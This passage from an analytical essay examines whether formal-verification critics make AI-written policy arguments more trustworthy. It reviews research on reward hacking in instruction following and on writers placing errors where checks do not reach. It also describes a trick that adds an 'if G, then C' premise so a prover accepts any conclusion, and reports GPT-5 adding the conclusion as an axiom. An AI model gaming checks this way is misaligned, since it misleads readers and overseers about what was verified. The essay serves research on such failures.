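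The team then tested the trained models on five real policies from a public set of 14. The model trained on sufficiency still cited nearly everything, with recall of 0.965. Its precision was 0.702, about the same as the 0.701 of the model before reinforcement learning. Its combined score of 0.779 was the highest of any model tested, though the differences were within the margin of error. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that the damage carried over and the combined score hid it. It would be safer to conclude that the padding carried over, because precision did not clearly fall.

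Training on the real policies was uninformative. Most decisions depended on only one or two features, so the task was too easy, and even the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps. The sufficiency verifier's damage was 0.033, with a standard error of 0.043.

These results come from models with about four billion parameters explaining decisions that follow exact rules. A larger model didn't fit on the available hardware, and several verifiers had only one run in the original experiment. A program could compute the damage because the explanations contain no vague claims or value judgements. The experiment shows that training against an incomplete check can increase errors the check doesn't cover, but not how often this would happen with arguments like the memo.

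### Instructions that a program can check

Instruction-following tasks offer evidence on more ordinary writing. A user might ask for a recipe that mentions a certain word three times. A short program can count the word but can't check whether the recipe is any good.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models with a reward for meeting such constraints. Their results for Tülu 3 8B, an open model, include two tests of constraints and one, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the quality of whole answers:

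| Test | Before | Constraint reward only | With a second reward for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (familiar constraints) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench (new constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (whole answers) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The constraint reward helped with constraints that the model had never practiced, but the quality of whole answers fell by more than a third. Scores on mathematics, general knowledge and difficult reasoning changed by no more than about two points, which suggests that the model had kept its abilities and mostly learned to put the constraints first. The second reward, another model's score for how well each answer dealt with the whole prompt, recovered most of the lost quality but removed most of the improvement on IFBench.

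In one extreme case, the trained model was asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, in an answer with at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted sections. It repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never worked out that the best price cut is 19.6 yuan.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a constraint can make a good answer harder to write. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a one-sentence summary in which each word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet. A model that starts obeying a constraint like this will probably write a worse summary, even with the same effort.

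Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, provide a way to separate quality lost because constraints are hard to meet from quality lost because models neglect the underlying request. They applied the same kind of training to five model configurations and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well each answer dealt with that request. On average, the share of answers that satisfied the constraints rose from 27% to 45%, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell by 2.05 points where a model had failed the constraints before training and passed afterwards, and by 1.26 points where it had passed both times. In the second group, the models already met the constraints before training, so the difficulty of meeting them can't easily explain the decline.

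This is the best evidence of displacement in ordinary writing, but it relies on a language model's ratings of whole answers, which don't show how many false statements each answer contained. Some of the decline probably came from answers leaving things out, because the smallest model's average answer shrank from 485 tokens (words or parts of words) to 152.

The effect also varied between models. Yoon and colleagues tested each configuration on nine further measures that covered more than machine-checkable constraints. The smallest model without a reasoning mode got worse on all nine, while a larger one with a reasoning mode improved on six. So the same training may have moved errors elsewhere in one model and led to some wider improvement in another. Five configurations are too few to tell whether size or reasoning made the difference.

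Publicly released models provide weaker evidence of the same effect. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints that Yoon and colleagues examined, the version after reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints but gave lower-quality answers. Its training also included other tasks, so the constraint reward may not be the only cause. They also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 9.33 on a request without constraints. When they added a requirement that the answer contain exactly five numbers, it returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00, although the verifier gave it full marks.

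Rewarding a second measurable quantity along with the first may not fix the problem. Yoon and colleagues added a reward for answers to which the original model assigned high probability given the bare request. This time the smallest model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Its answers grew to 1,677 tokens and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, slightly lower than with the constraint reward alone.

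The final method gives a bonus only when an answer's likelihood falls within a range, and no reward when it is above that range. The range is set using two answers from the original model, one written with the constraints and one without. Across the five configurations, this raised constraint satisfaction to 35% and left quality at 4.59, about where it started. Avoiding the loss of quality meant giving up more than half of the improvement in constraint satisfaction.

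Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting behavior was less useful. With a strong enough penalty, the smallest model kept its original quality, but its constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%, so the penalty prevented displacement mainly by limiting how much the model learned.

### Training on verifiable logic steps

The experiments so far rewarded fairly superficial features of an answer. A formal critic can check whether each conclusion follows, which is closer to what a reader wants. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic problems with a reward of this kind. The model reasons in ordinary language, then writes a structured summary that lists each conclusion in formal notation with the statements it depends on. A prover checks every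 step in the summary.

The reward is 1 if the answer is right and the prover verifies every step, 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails, 0.1 if only the format is right, and 0 otherwise. For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained another copy with a reward based only on the final answer and the format. A language model then judged whether each response had both the right answer and valid reasoning, a measure they call soundness.

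| Problems | Reward | Right answers | Right answers with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Final answer | 91.3% | 22.0% |
| Hard | Verified steps | 93.0% | 76.1% |
| Harder than any in training | Final answer | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Harder than any in training | Verified steps | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Valid reasoning became much more common, with no loss of accuracy. On a second type of puzzle, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, the share of right answers with valid reasoning rose from 48% to 81% for the largest puzzles. By contrast, the second stage of the fine-tuning by Feng and colleagues, described earlier, raised pass rates but barely changed accuracy.

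It is less clear whether any *unchecked* reasoning improved. The prover checks the summary but not the ordinary-language text before it, and Chen and colleagues warn that the checked statements may not cover the whole reasoning path. If the text improved too, that would be a kind of benefit the multitask model leaves out. But they report a single score for the whole path, which doesn't separate the text from the summary. They also compared the judge's verdicts with their own on only 20 responses. The judge did well on these, though it was slightly too strict with the model trained on verified steps.

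The problems were also unusually well suited to formal checking because each premise came with a formal translation, so the model never had to decide what "modest" means or whether a cause was missing. Chen and colleagues describe one of the comparison model's errors as a "commonsense shortcut", in which it concluded that someone had overcome a challenge because he was facing adversity and had either stayed motivated or pursued his goals. This is an error in a logic problem, but in a policy memo a plausible inference from incomplete evidence may be the best available, and a model trained to avoid such inferences might leave out something the reader needs.

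The design of the check also mattered. When Chen and colleagues required complete Lean proofs instead of structured summaries, the model earned the full reward on only 14% of the hard problems. Many of the proofs that passed used a single general-purpose command and had little to do with the reasoning in the text. The share of valid reasoning reached 33% on the hard problems but fell from 11.9% to 10.5% on the harder ones.

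### Mixed arguments

No published experiment seems to have trained a model against a formal critic on arguments it could only partly check, and then graded the steps it couldn't check. It's unclear from existing results what would happen. Rewarding models for meeting constraints usually made the rest of the answer worse, but those constraints were often unrelated to the request, whereas the sums in a memo are part of its argument. Rewarding valid logic greatly improved reasoning, but the problems used had almost no vague, causal or evaluative content.

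A direct test could adapt the blind comparison from the previous section. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same questions for the same number of steps. They would reward one copy only for its final recommendation and the other for both its recommendation and passing the formal critic. Graders would then mark the remainder as before.

They would have to record missing steps too. Suppose the model trained against the critic learned to leave out S3, S4 and S5 and go straight from the injury figures to the recommendation. The memo would then contain fewer false statements outside the checked steps, so a simple error count would improve. But the recommendation would still depend on the assumption that the lower limit caused the fall, and the council could no longer see that assumption in the text.

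## Deliberate manipulation by a writer who knows what is checked

If a memo goes straight from the injury figures to the recommendation, the model that wrote it may never have considered other causes, or it may have read about the roadworks and left them out because the critic checks only the sums. The memo and the critic's verdict could be the same in both cases.

The location of an error is therefore poor evidence of manipulation. In the ten-step example, 93% of the surviving errors were in the unchecked steps although nobody had tried to put them there. Call an error *placed* if the writer had the information to avoid it and would have done so if the check had covered that step. There are two more innocent possibilities:

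| | Would a different check have prevented the error? | Was the writer aware of the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | No | No |
| Neglect | Yes | No |
| Placement | Yes | Yes |

Researchers could answer the first question by giving a model the same questions twice, telling it once that Lean will check the sums and once that a traffic engineer will review the causal claims. Accidental causal errors would be equally common both times, but causal errors that came from neglect or were placed deliberately would be rarer when the model expected the engineer's review.

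To distinguish neglect from placement, they could include a note about the roadworks in the model's source material and read its reasoning. If the reasoning always includes the roadworks as a possible explanation for the fall, but the memo includes them only when the engineer will review it, that would be strong evidence of placement. If the reasoning never includes them, that would be weaker evidence of neglect, because a model's written reasoning may be incomplete.

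The direction of the errors is weak evidence of manipulation. If nine of ten errors favor the recommendation, chance is an unlikely explanation, since ten coin tosses produce nine or more heads only about 1% of the time. But a writer who sincerely believed in the lower limit would also make lopsided errors.

### A premise that makes any conclusion follow

A writer can argue for any conclusion without breaking the rules of logic. Let G be everything the critic has checked and C be any conclusion. The writer only has to add one unchecked premise, "if G, then C".

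In standard logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if G and "if G, then C" are both true, C must also be true, and the argument is valid. In Lean, if g is a proof of G and h is the added premise, the whole proof of C is "h g".

This works whatever C happens to be. In the speed-limit memo, G could be the statement that injuries fell from 120 to 90 and that a quarter of 800 is 200. A prover will accept all three of these premises and derive the conclusion of each:

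- If G, then the city should adopt the lower limit.
- If G, then the city should abolish the lower limit.
- If G, then the city should build an opera house.

Checking that the premises are consistent doesn't help much. Together, the premises G and "if G, then C" are equivalent to G and C, so they contradict each other only if G rules out C. An argument for an opera house based on an injury count would pass this check, because no injury count rules out an opera house.

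The added premise, "if G, then C", is also the weakest one that makes C follow from G. Any other premise that does this must imply "if G, then C", so it is at least as strong. Once G is established, "if G, then C" is exactly as likely to be true as C, so a judge deciding whether to accept the premise is deciding whether the conclusion is true.

The memo spreads this premise over several reasonable-looking steps. The recommendation can be derived from S5 and the rule about costs and benefits, without the injury figures. A prover would still have passed S6 if S1 had shown a rise in injuries.

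Philosophers know this problem from work on enthymemes, arguments with an unstated premise. Jacquette (1996), in *Charity and the Reiteration Problem for Enthymemes*, points out that adding a conditional that restates the argument will make any enthymeme valid, but that we can't ban all such premises because some are legitimate. For example, the council might already have voted to extend the limit if injuries fell by at least 20%. The conditional would then be true, and anyone could look it up in the minutes. *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* (2010) defends adding the conditional but accepts that doing so may make even clearly invalid reasoning valid.

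*Inference Claims* (Hitchcock, 2017) offers a stricter standard, under which the added premise should be a general rule that covers the argument and would also hold in other circumstances. For the memo, the rule might be "the city should keep any change that precedes a 25% fall in injuries". This is much easier to attack, because it would also require the city to keep the roadworks. A council member can judge the rule by testing it on other cases, which a prover can't do.

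Mathematicians can be stricter still, because they can refuse all extra premises. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a proof in quantum complexity theory for which language-model agents wrote all the Lean code. An automatic audit confirmed that the main theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The audit would not catch a premise added as a condition in the theorem's statement, so one of the original paper's authors and the project team read the statement and all its definitions, looking for unintended conditions and weakened conclusions. A policy memo could not pass the axiom audit, because it relies on facts such as injury counts, which don't follow from the axioms of mathematics.

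Language models can also write bridging premises on request. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), a model proposes the implicit premises that connect a stated premise to a claim, and a solver tests whether the claim follows. A follow-up, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), gives the model the desired relationship in advance and has it supply a premise that either makes the claim follow or contradicts it. This is a sensible way to reconstruct what an honest author left unsaid, but a writer who had already chosen a conclusion could just as easily use it to find premises that support it.

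### Whether checked facts make lying harder

The limit on validity checks may matter less than it seems, because readers don't accept every premise that would complete a proof. A council, for example, would reject the premise about the opera house. A false story also has to fit the facts that the critic has confirmed, and each additional fact leaves fewer plausible false stories. A liar may have to work harder than an honest writer to keep the story consistent.

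*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports experiments in which language models argued for and against their own prior beliefs on subjective questions. The results supported the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, although the paper leaves open whether this will hold for highly capable models. Refuting a lie also requires an opponent, and the memo's writer has none.

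The checked facts in the memo do rule out some stories. The writer can't claim that injuries on the pilot streets halved, or that extending the limit would prevent 1,000 injuries in a city that has 800. The writer would also find it hard to argue that the limit made the streets more dangerous.

However, the facts don't help the council choose between the limit and the roadworks, which is the choice that matters most. The injury counts fit both explanations equally well, so a council that started with odds of two to one in favor of the limit still has those odds after Lean has checked every sum.

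Suppose a traffic count shows that traffic on the pilot streets also fell by 25%. Injuries per vehicle would then be unchanged, because 90 ÷ 0.75 = 120. If this count is nine times as likely under the roadworks explanation as under the limit explanation, the odds in favor of the limit move from 2:1 to 2:9, and its probability falls from 67% to 18%.

The writer could still reply that drivers avoided the pilot streets because of the lower limit. S3 would then be true, but the forecast of 200 fewer injuries would be doubtful, since some accidents may have moved to other streets. Injury counts from neighboring streets could test that reply too. So the counter-argument works when each new fact distinguishes between the remaining explanations.

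A manipulative writer won't volunteer facts like these. It can leave out the traffic count and choose true statements that fit both explanations, and the critic will check only the statements it receives. Checking facts therefore constrains a dishonest writer much more if somebody else chooses some of the facts. It constrains S5 least, because counts of injuries or vehicles don't determine how much an avoided injury is worth.

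### A test of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models exploit the fact that a proof can be valid even if the translation it relies on is unfaithful. Earlier research had found that reasoning models sometimes exploit gaps in an evaluation. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both now more than a year old, on 303 logic problems from the benchmarks FOLIO (203) and Multi-LogiEval (100). Each problem has premises in English and a conclusion that may follow from them, contradict them or, in FOLIO, do neither.

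The models had to write their own Lean axioms for the premises, so they had plenty of opportunity to cheat. In the single-pass conditions, a model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together:

- *Baseline*: the model chose its own answer.
- *Directed*: the model had to prove a specified answer or report failure. It tried each problem twice, once for "true" and once for "false".
- *Nudged*: the same, with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and without an example of a model reporting failure.

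The researchers ran each condition three times. The models mostly did not force a proof. In the baseline condition, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were correct, and they answered "uncertain" on 27% to 43% of problems. When told which answer to prove, they reported failure 40% to 76% of the time.

A faithful translation of consistent premises should not allow proofs of both a conclusion and its negation. Kim and colleagues removed eight faulty FOLIO problems, seven of which had contradictory premises. On the remaining problems, DeepSeek-R1 never proved both, and GPT-5 did so on four, all in the nudged condition. This was more common on Multi-LogiEval, partly because some of its questions are ambiguous.

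Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged the translations behind 124 wrong answers from the two models:

| Condition | Wrong answer, faithful translation | Wrong answer, unfaithful translation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31 | 4 |
| Directed | 32 | 8 |
| Nudged | 32 | 17 |

Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in single-pass generation, which seems right given how many problems the models attempted. But the last two rows suggest that the nudge had some effect. With the nudge, the number of faithful failures stayed the same and the number of unfaithful ones doubled. The counts are small, and the condition changed both the hint and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered.

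### What happened in two stages

Kim and colleagues also split the work into two stages. In the first, the model wrote the axioms and theorem with a placeholder for the proof. In the second, it received this code and the original problem, and had to fill in the proof without changing anything else. Comparing the code from the two stages reveals any change to the axioms.

GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs (about 12%). Two of those runs involved faulty problems. In 59 of the other 105, it stated the conclusion as an axiom, which, given the other premises, is equivalent to adding "if G, then C". It added common knowledge in 17 runs, added invented facts in 13, and created a contradiction, from which anything follows, in 12. The judge classified two of the remaining four as other errors and accepted two as faithful.

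DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms only twice. It made its mistakes in the first stage, where it mistranslated premises, so comparing the two stages did not reveal them. In one problem that illustrates the difference, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs the unstated premise that Tokyo hosted those games.

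GPT-5 translated the premise as a statement about a place, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". It then correctly answered "true", and the judge did not notice the mistranslation.

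Kim and colleagues count a translation as gaming if it is unfaithful and its errors let a proof compile that would not have compiled under a faithful translation. Because this defines gaming by its outcome, nobody has to guess at a model's motives. But an honest misreading can also count as gaming, and so can the silent corrections described earlier, where a translator writes 200 in place of the memo's 250. A deliberate distortion doesn't count if the proof fails to compile.

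The results therefore don't establish intent, and some details point away from it. GPT-5 added an axiom on 88 problems, but on 73 of them it did so in only some of the runs. On those 73, the runs with added axioms took an average of 2.06 attempts and the others took 1.31, so the model probably added axioms after an honest proof had failed. In the Olympic example, GPT-5 gave the final answer "uncertain" and acknowledged that the added axiom was illegitimate, so it wasn't hiding what it had done. A system that recorded only whether Lean accepted the code would still have logged a pass.

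Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the design of the task may itself have caused unfaithful code. For 131 of the 203 FOLIO problems, the conclusion is false or uncertain, so a faithful translation of it usually has no proof. Yet in the second stage the model was told to write complete code with a valid proof and was not allowed to return to the first stage. It could still answer "uncertain", but it had no approved way to leave the proof unfinished.

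The lack of evidence for gaming also doesn't show that none occurred, because the study could have missed it. The main signals were wrong answers, proofs in both directions and changes between stages. A mistranslation that leads to the right answer triggers none of these, although Kim and colleagues also sampled some correct answers. When they checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found six errors the judge had missed and some false alarms. In one problem, the judge missed that DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max *adores*. The model reached "uncertain" in its reasoning but answered "true", when the correct answer was "false".

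A follow-up could tell GPT-5 that a program will compare the axioms from the two stages. If it then stopped adding axioms and began mistranslating premises in the first stage, that would be much better evidence that it was responding to the check.

### Persuading readers through informal claims

Placing a false claim in S3 is useful only if readers believe it. Language models appear to be very good at making informal claims persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation with a model or a human. The models shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. In the fourth, a model was about three times as effective as professional canvassers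 at raising small charitable donations.

The models' advantage seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to messages of human length and speed, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

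These are correlations, so they don't prove that a false claim persuades as well as a true one. The researchers also instructed the models to persuade, and no formal critic was involved. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, though a council might vote on a memo the same week it reads it, when the effect may still be large.

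The results suggest that a manipulative writer could add uncheckable claims to the memo in support of S3. Ten such sentences about driver behavior would reduce coverage from 3 of 6 steps to 3 of 16, or 19%. A system that reported coverage would show the drop, but one that reported only that every checked step had passed would give both versions the same result.

It is less clear whether models learn to mislead people without being told to persuade. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, seemed to show that they do. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people are likely to approve. Human evaluators with a few minutes per answer approved more of the models' answers after this training, although the models had barely become more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose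 by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. In their feedback on the reading answers, evaluators described invented evidence and subtle causal fallacies, the sort of errors that could survive in S3.

That result now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, never received the story. They fixed these problems in one of the three setups and switched to a newer model with a longer context window. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues told them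 that they had limited the information deliberately, to reflect how people evaluate answers in practice.

Even if the cuts were a mistake, the original setup resembles the memo. A council with no traffic data can judge S3 only by how plausible it sounds, so a reward based on the council's approval would also depend on plausibility. But Chandna and colleagues also ran the newer model with the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model. Its accuracy stayed close to chance, yet it did not gain reward by becoming less accurate, so missing information alone may not be enough to teach a model to mislead.

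## Whether a passed check raises trust in the whole argument

A memo can mislead a council even if its writer never meant it to. Suppose the council receives the speed-limit memo with the note "formally checked". The critic has passed S1, S2 and the inference in S6, but a council member who knows nothing about provers may think the note also covers the claim about causes. A pass may justify some extra trust, and we need to know how much before we can tell whether a reader trusts the memo too much.

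### What a pass is worth

Suppose half of all writers are careful and half are careless. Careful writers pass the formal check 90% of the time and get 5% of their unchecked steps wrong. Careless writers pass 50% of the time and get 20% wrong. If an argument has four unchecked steps, the chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% for a careful writer and 0.80⁴ ≈ 41% for a careless one. For a reader who doesn't know the result of the check, the chance is the average of the two, 61%.

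A pass makes it more likely that the writer is careful:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 64%.

The chance that all four unchecked steps are right is now 0.64 × 81% + 0.36 × 41% ≈ 67%. So the six-point rise is rational, even though the critic never examined those steps. A failed check would be more informative. Only one failed argument in six comes from a careful writer, so the chance would fall to 48%.

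Belief in the argument *as a whole* should rise much more. If a pass means that every checked step is right, the chance that the entire argument is right rises from 47% to 67%. A reader whose opinion of the unchecked steps stayed the same would still raise their estimate to 61%, because the check has ruled out errors in the other steps. Only the last six points are trust spillover. A survey that asked how far people trusted the whole memo would mix the two effects, so researchers have to ask about steps like S3 separately.

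The rational change is smaller still for a single step. In this example, a pass multiplies the odds that any one unchecked step is right by about 1.24. The council member in the first section gave S3 even odds and moved to 70% after the pass, but with the same multiplier, 55% would have been reasonable. Even a check that no careless writer could pass would justify only 73%.

All of this depends on careless writers failing more often than careful ones, and training can remove that difference:

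| Careful writers who pass | Careless writers who pass | Chance that all four unchecked steps are right, after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 70% | 64% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 80% | 90% | 60% |

In the third row, careless writers have learned to pass as often as careful ones without making fewer errors elsewhere, so a pass leaves the original 61% unchanged. In the last row, a pass counts slightly against the argument. That could happen if careful writers attempted more difficult claims, which are harder to translate, while careless writers stuck to trivial sums.

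Training might also turn careless writers into careful ones. If it succeeded completely, the chance would be 81% both before and after the reader saw the pass. The improvement would be a reason to trust the model, but the pass on a particular memo would not raise that trust any further.

A reader usually can't tell which row applies, because the note on the memo is the same whether the model has never encountered the critic or has trained against it for thousands of steps. Someone who learned from older models that a pass justifies adding six points would keep adding them when it no longer did. That mistake is small in this example, and becomes serious only if people respond to a pass much more strongly than the calculation supports.

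### A formally verified robo-advisor

No experiment has directly tested how people respond to mixed arguments. The nearest evidence concerns a verified product, verified mathematics, labelled headlines and chatbot citations.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and to choose how much of it an online bank's advisor should invest. (The abstract gives €10,000, which must be a slip, because the average investment was over €55,000.) One group had a software advisor with no quality assurance. A second had the same software with a certificate from a well-known German inspection agency. A third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed the software worked correctly, and a fourth had a certified human advisor.

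This is reasonably similar to a mixed argument. The proof was supposed to cover whether the software respected a client's goals and attitude to risk, but not how the investments would perform, which no proof could show and which most investors care about most. If proving one part raised trust in the whole, people should have trusted the verified advisor more and given it more money.

| | No assurance | Certified | Formally verified | Human |
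|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Feeling of understanding the advisor (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Trust was slightly lower with the proof than without it, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is about −0.34 to +0.10 points. This is decent evidence against a large increase in trust, at least for a badge presented in this way.

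The investment figures are harder to interpret. Tausch and colleagues emphasize the €15,000 difference between the medians and suggest that proofs might influence behavior without people noticing. But neither of their statistical tests found a difference between the three software groups. The verified advisor received about €4,300 more on average than the one with no assurance, which is only about 1.1 standard errors. Medians are also unstable in data like these because people choose round numbers. The most common investment was €80,000 in the verified group and €50,000 in the others. The verified group also had the largest share of people who invested nothing, 7.5% compared with 5.4% for the advisor without assurance. The results are consistent with no effect and with an increase of €10,000.

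The one clear effect was that people felt they understood the advisor better. Tausch and colleagues treat this as a benefit of verification, but the questionnaire measured only perceived understanding, and the description of the proof said almost nothing about how the software chose investments. A council member who felt better informed about the speed limit because of a Lean proof would be making a similar mistake, even if the proof didn't raise anyone's trust.

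Tausch and colleagues also expected a bad result to hurt the verified advisor most, because anyone who had taken the proof as a promise of profit would feel let down. They found no clear sign of this. The result affected ratings far more than the proof did. Participants who learned that their money had grown by 10% a year rated the advisor's dependability at 4.91 out of 7, while those who learned that it had shrunk by 3% a year rated it 3.42, although the text attributed both outcomes partly to the market.

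The badge may have done so little for several reasons. Most people have never heard of formal verification, the study explained it only briefly, and participants had none of their own money at stake. Participants also read a warning that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes, and a badge without any warning might have more influence. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor in which a seal certified an online shop's business practices and security but led customers to expect better products. That result is much closer to trust spillover than anything in the robo-advisor experiment.

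### Verified steps in students' proofs

Readers may respond differently when they can see what a prover has done. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) observed 23 university students using the LeanSide system to check their linear algebra proofs. The students wrote in ordinary mathematical language. LeanSide translated each step into Lean, tried to prove it, and displayed an English version of the Lean statement beside the original. Proven steps turned green, and the others got an error message.

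Experts judged whether each student's step was correct and whether LeanSide had translated it faithfully. LeanSide unfaithfully translated 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of the 117 incorrect ones (19%), so a translation was about eleven times as likely to be unfaithful when the student's step was wrong. The silent correction described earlier also occurred with these real users. In 12 cases, LeanSide repaired a small slip, such as a missing transpose, because the Lean statement would not compile otherwise.

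A green mark was still good evidence that a step was correct. The published counts imply that at most 23 incorrect steps and at least 980 correct ones turned green. So at most 2.3% of the green steps were wrong, compared with 10% of all steps.

But a green mark did not always mean that Lean had proved something. LeanSide automatically marks declarations green, including assumptions, because students are free to assume what they like. This rarely matters in a mathematics exercise, where the question normally supplies the assumptions, but in the memo, "assume that the lower limit caused the fall" would turn green. LeanSide also marked one incorrect step green because it had classified the step as a repetition of known facts, which it doesn't verify.

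Guo and colleagues asked students to rate their confidence in each proof from 1 to 5 before submitting it, and recorded how they reacted to the verdict. When LeanSide passed a whole proof that a student had doubted, the student's confidence rose only as they went through the steps and saw that each translation matched the intended meaning. One student who had rated a proof 2 was merely surprised when it passed, but became more confident after reading the translations and an extra comment on the step that had seemed doubtful.

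This is encouraging, because the students seem to have withheld their trust until they knew what the prover had proved. But the evidence is thin, because Guo and colleagues describe individual students without reporting average changes in confidence, and had no comparison group that saw only a final verdict.

The students agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps. In three cases a student missed an unfaithful translation, usually because the step was green and the student was busy with steps that had error messages. Even if a formal critic doesn't change readers' beliefs directly, it may influence them by drawing their attention to the steps it flags, which leaves less time for the rest.

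Some of the trust also came from knowing that a proof existed. Of the 23 students, 20 found it useful to know there was code behind the feedback, although reading the code told them nothing else they needed. One of them said, "I trust the system more because I know there is code behind." Two of the other three found problems by reading the comments in the code. One found that a green step was true only because both sides of an equation were zero, and the other found that the prover had used the proof's final conclusion to justify one of the steps leading to it.

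A council member is in a weaker position than these students, who had written the proofs and so knew what each step was supposed to mean. Most of the students were also studying computer science. Some of their steps were vague, but they could rewrite those in precise mathematics, and linear algebra involves no causal claims or value judgements. The study provides a fair amount of evidence about whether people trust steps that a prover has checked, but very little about whether that trust extends to steps like S3.

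### Claims without a label

Readers can also overestimate how much a checker has examined. If a critic flags errors in some steps, a reader may conclude that it examined the other steps and found nothing wrong.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, describe this effect for news headlines. Their Bayesian model starts from a reader's belief that a headline is true, the chance that fact-checkers have examined it, and the chance that they made a mistake. In the simplest case, the fact-checkers never make mistakes and put a warning on every false headline they examine. A true headline then never carries a warning, while a false one escapes with probability 1 − c, where c is the chance that someone checked it. If the reader's starting belief is p, Bayes' rule gives

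belief after seeing no warning = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

If a reader starts at 50%, their belief rises to 57% when c is a quarter, 67% when it is a half and 80% when it is three quarters. These increases are rational, provided the reader is right about c. If the fact-checkers also label the headlines they confirm, a headline without a label must be unchecked, and the reader should stay at 50%.

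For S3 the true value of c is zero, because the critic cannot check a causal claim. But a council member who thought there was a 57% chance that the critic had checked S3 would raise their confidence in it from 50% to 70%. In the earlier calculation, inferring from a pass that the writer is careful could justify a rise to only 55%. A mistake about what the critic covers could therefore cause much more spillover than a reasonable inference about the writer.

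Pennycook and colleagues tested the model with two experiments. In the first, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw a "disputed" warning on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of labeled headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. It also raised the average rating of unlabeled false headlines from 0.220 to 0.229, and of true headlines from 0.530 to 0.542. Both increases are statistically significant but small, at about 0.01.

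The second experiment asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline. The warning was now the word "FALSE" in red across the picture, on three quarters of the false headlines. It cut the share of people willing to pass on those headlines from 29.8% to 16.1%. A third group also saw "TRUE" on three quarters of the true headlines. For headlines without a label, the results were:

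| Headlines without a label | When no headlines had labels | When only false headlines had labels | When true headlines had labels too |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

The middle column shows the implied truth effect. In the last column, the effect is slightly reversed, as people became more reluctant to share anything without a label.

The increase in the middle column may have been reasonable. Pennycook and colleagues had told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and that headlines found to be true would carry no label. By the formula above, someone who was 50% confident that a headline was true should have become 80% confident on seeing that it had no label. Willingness to share isn't the same as belief, so we can't compare the two figures directly, but nothing here suggests that people overreacted.

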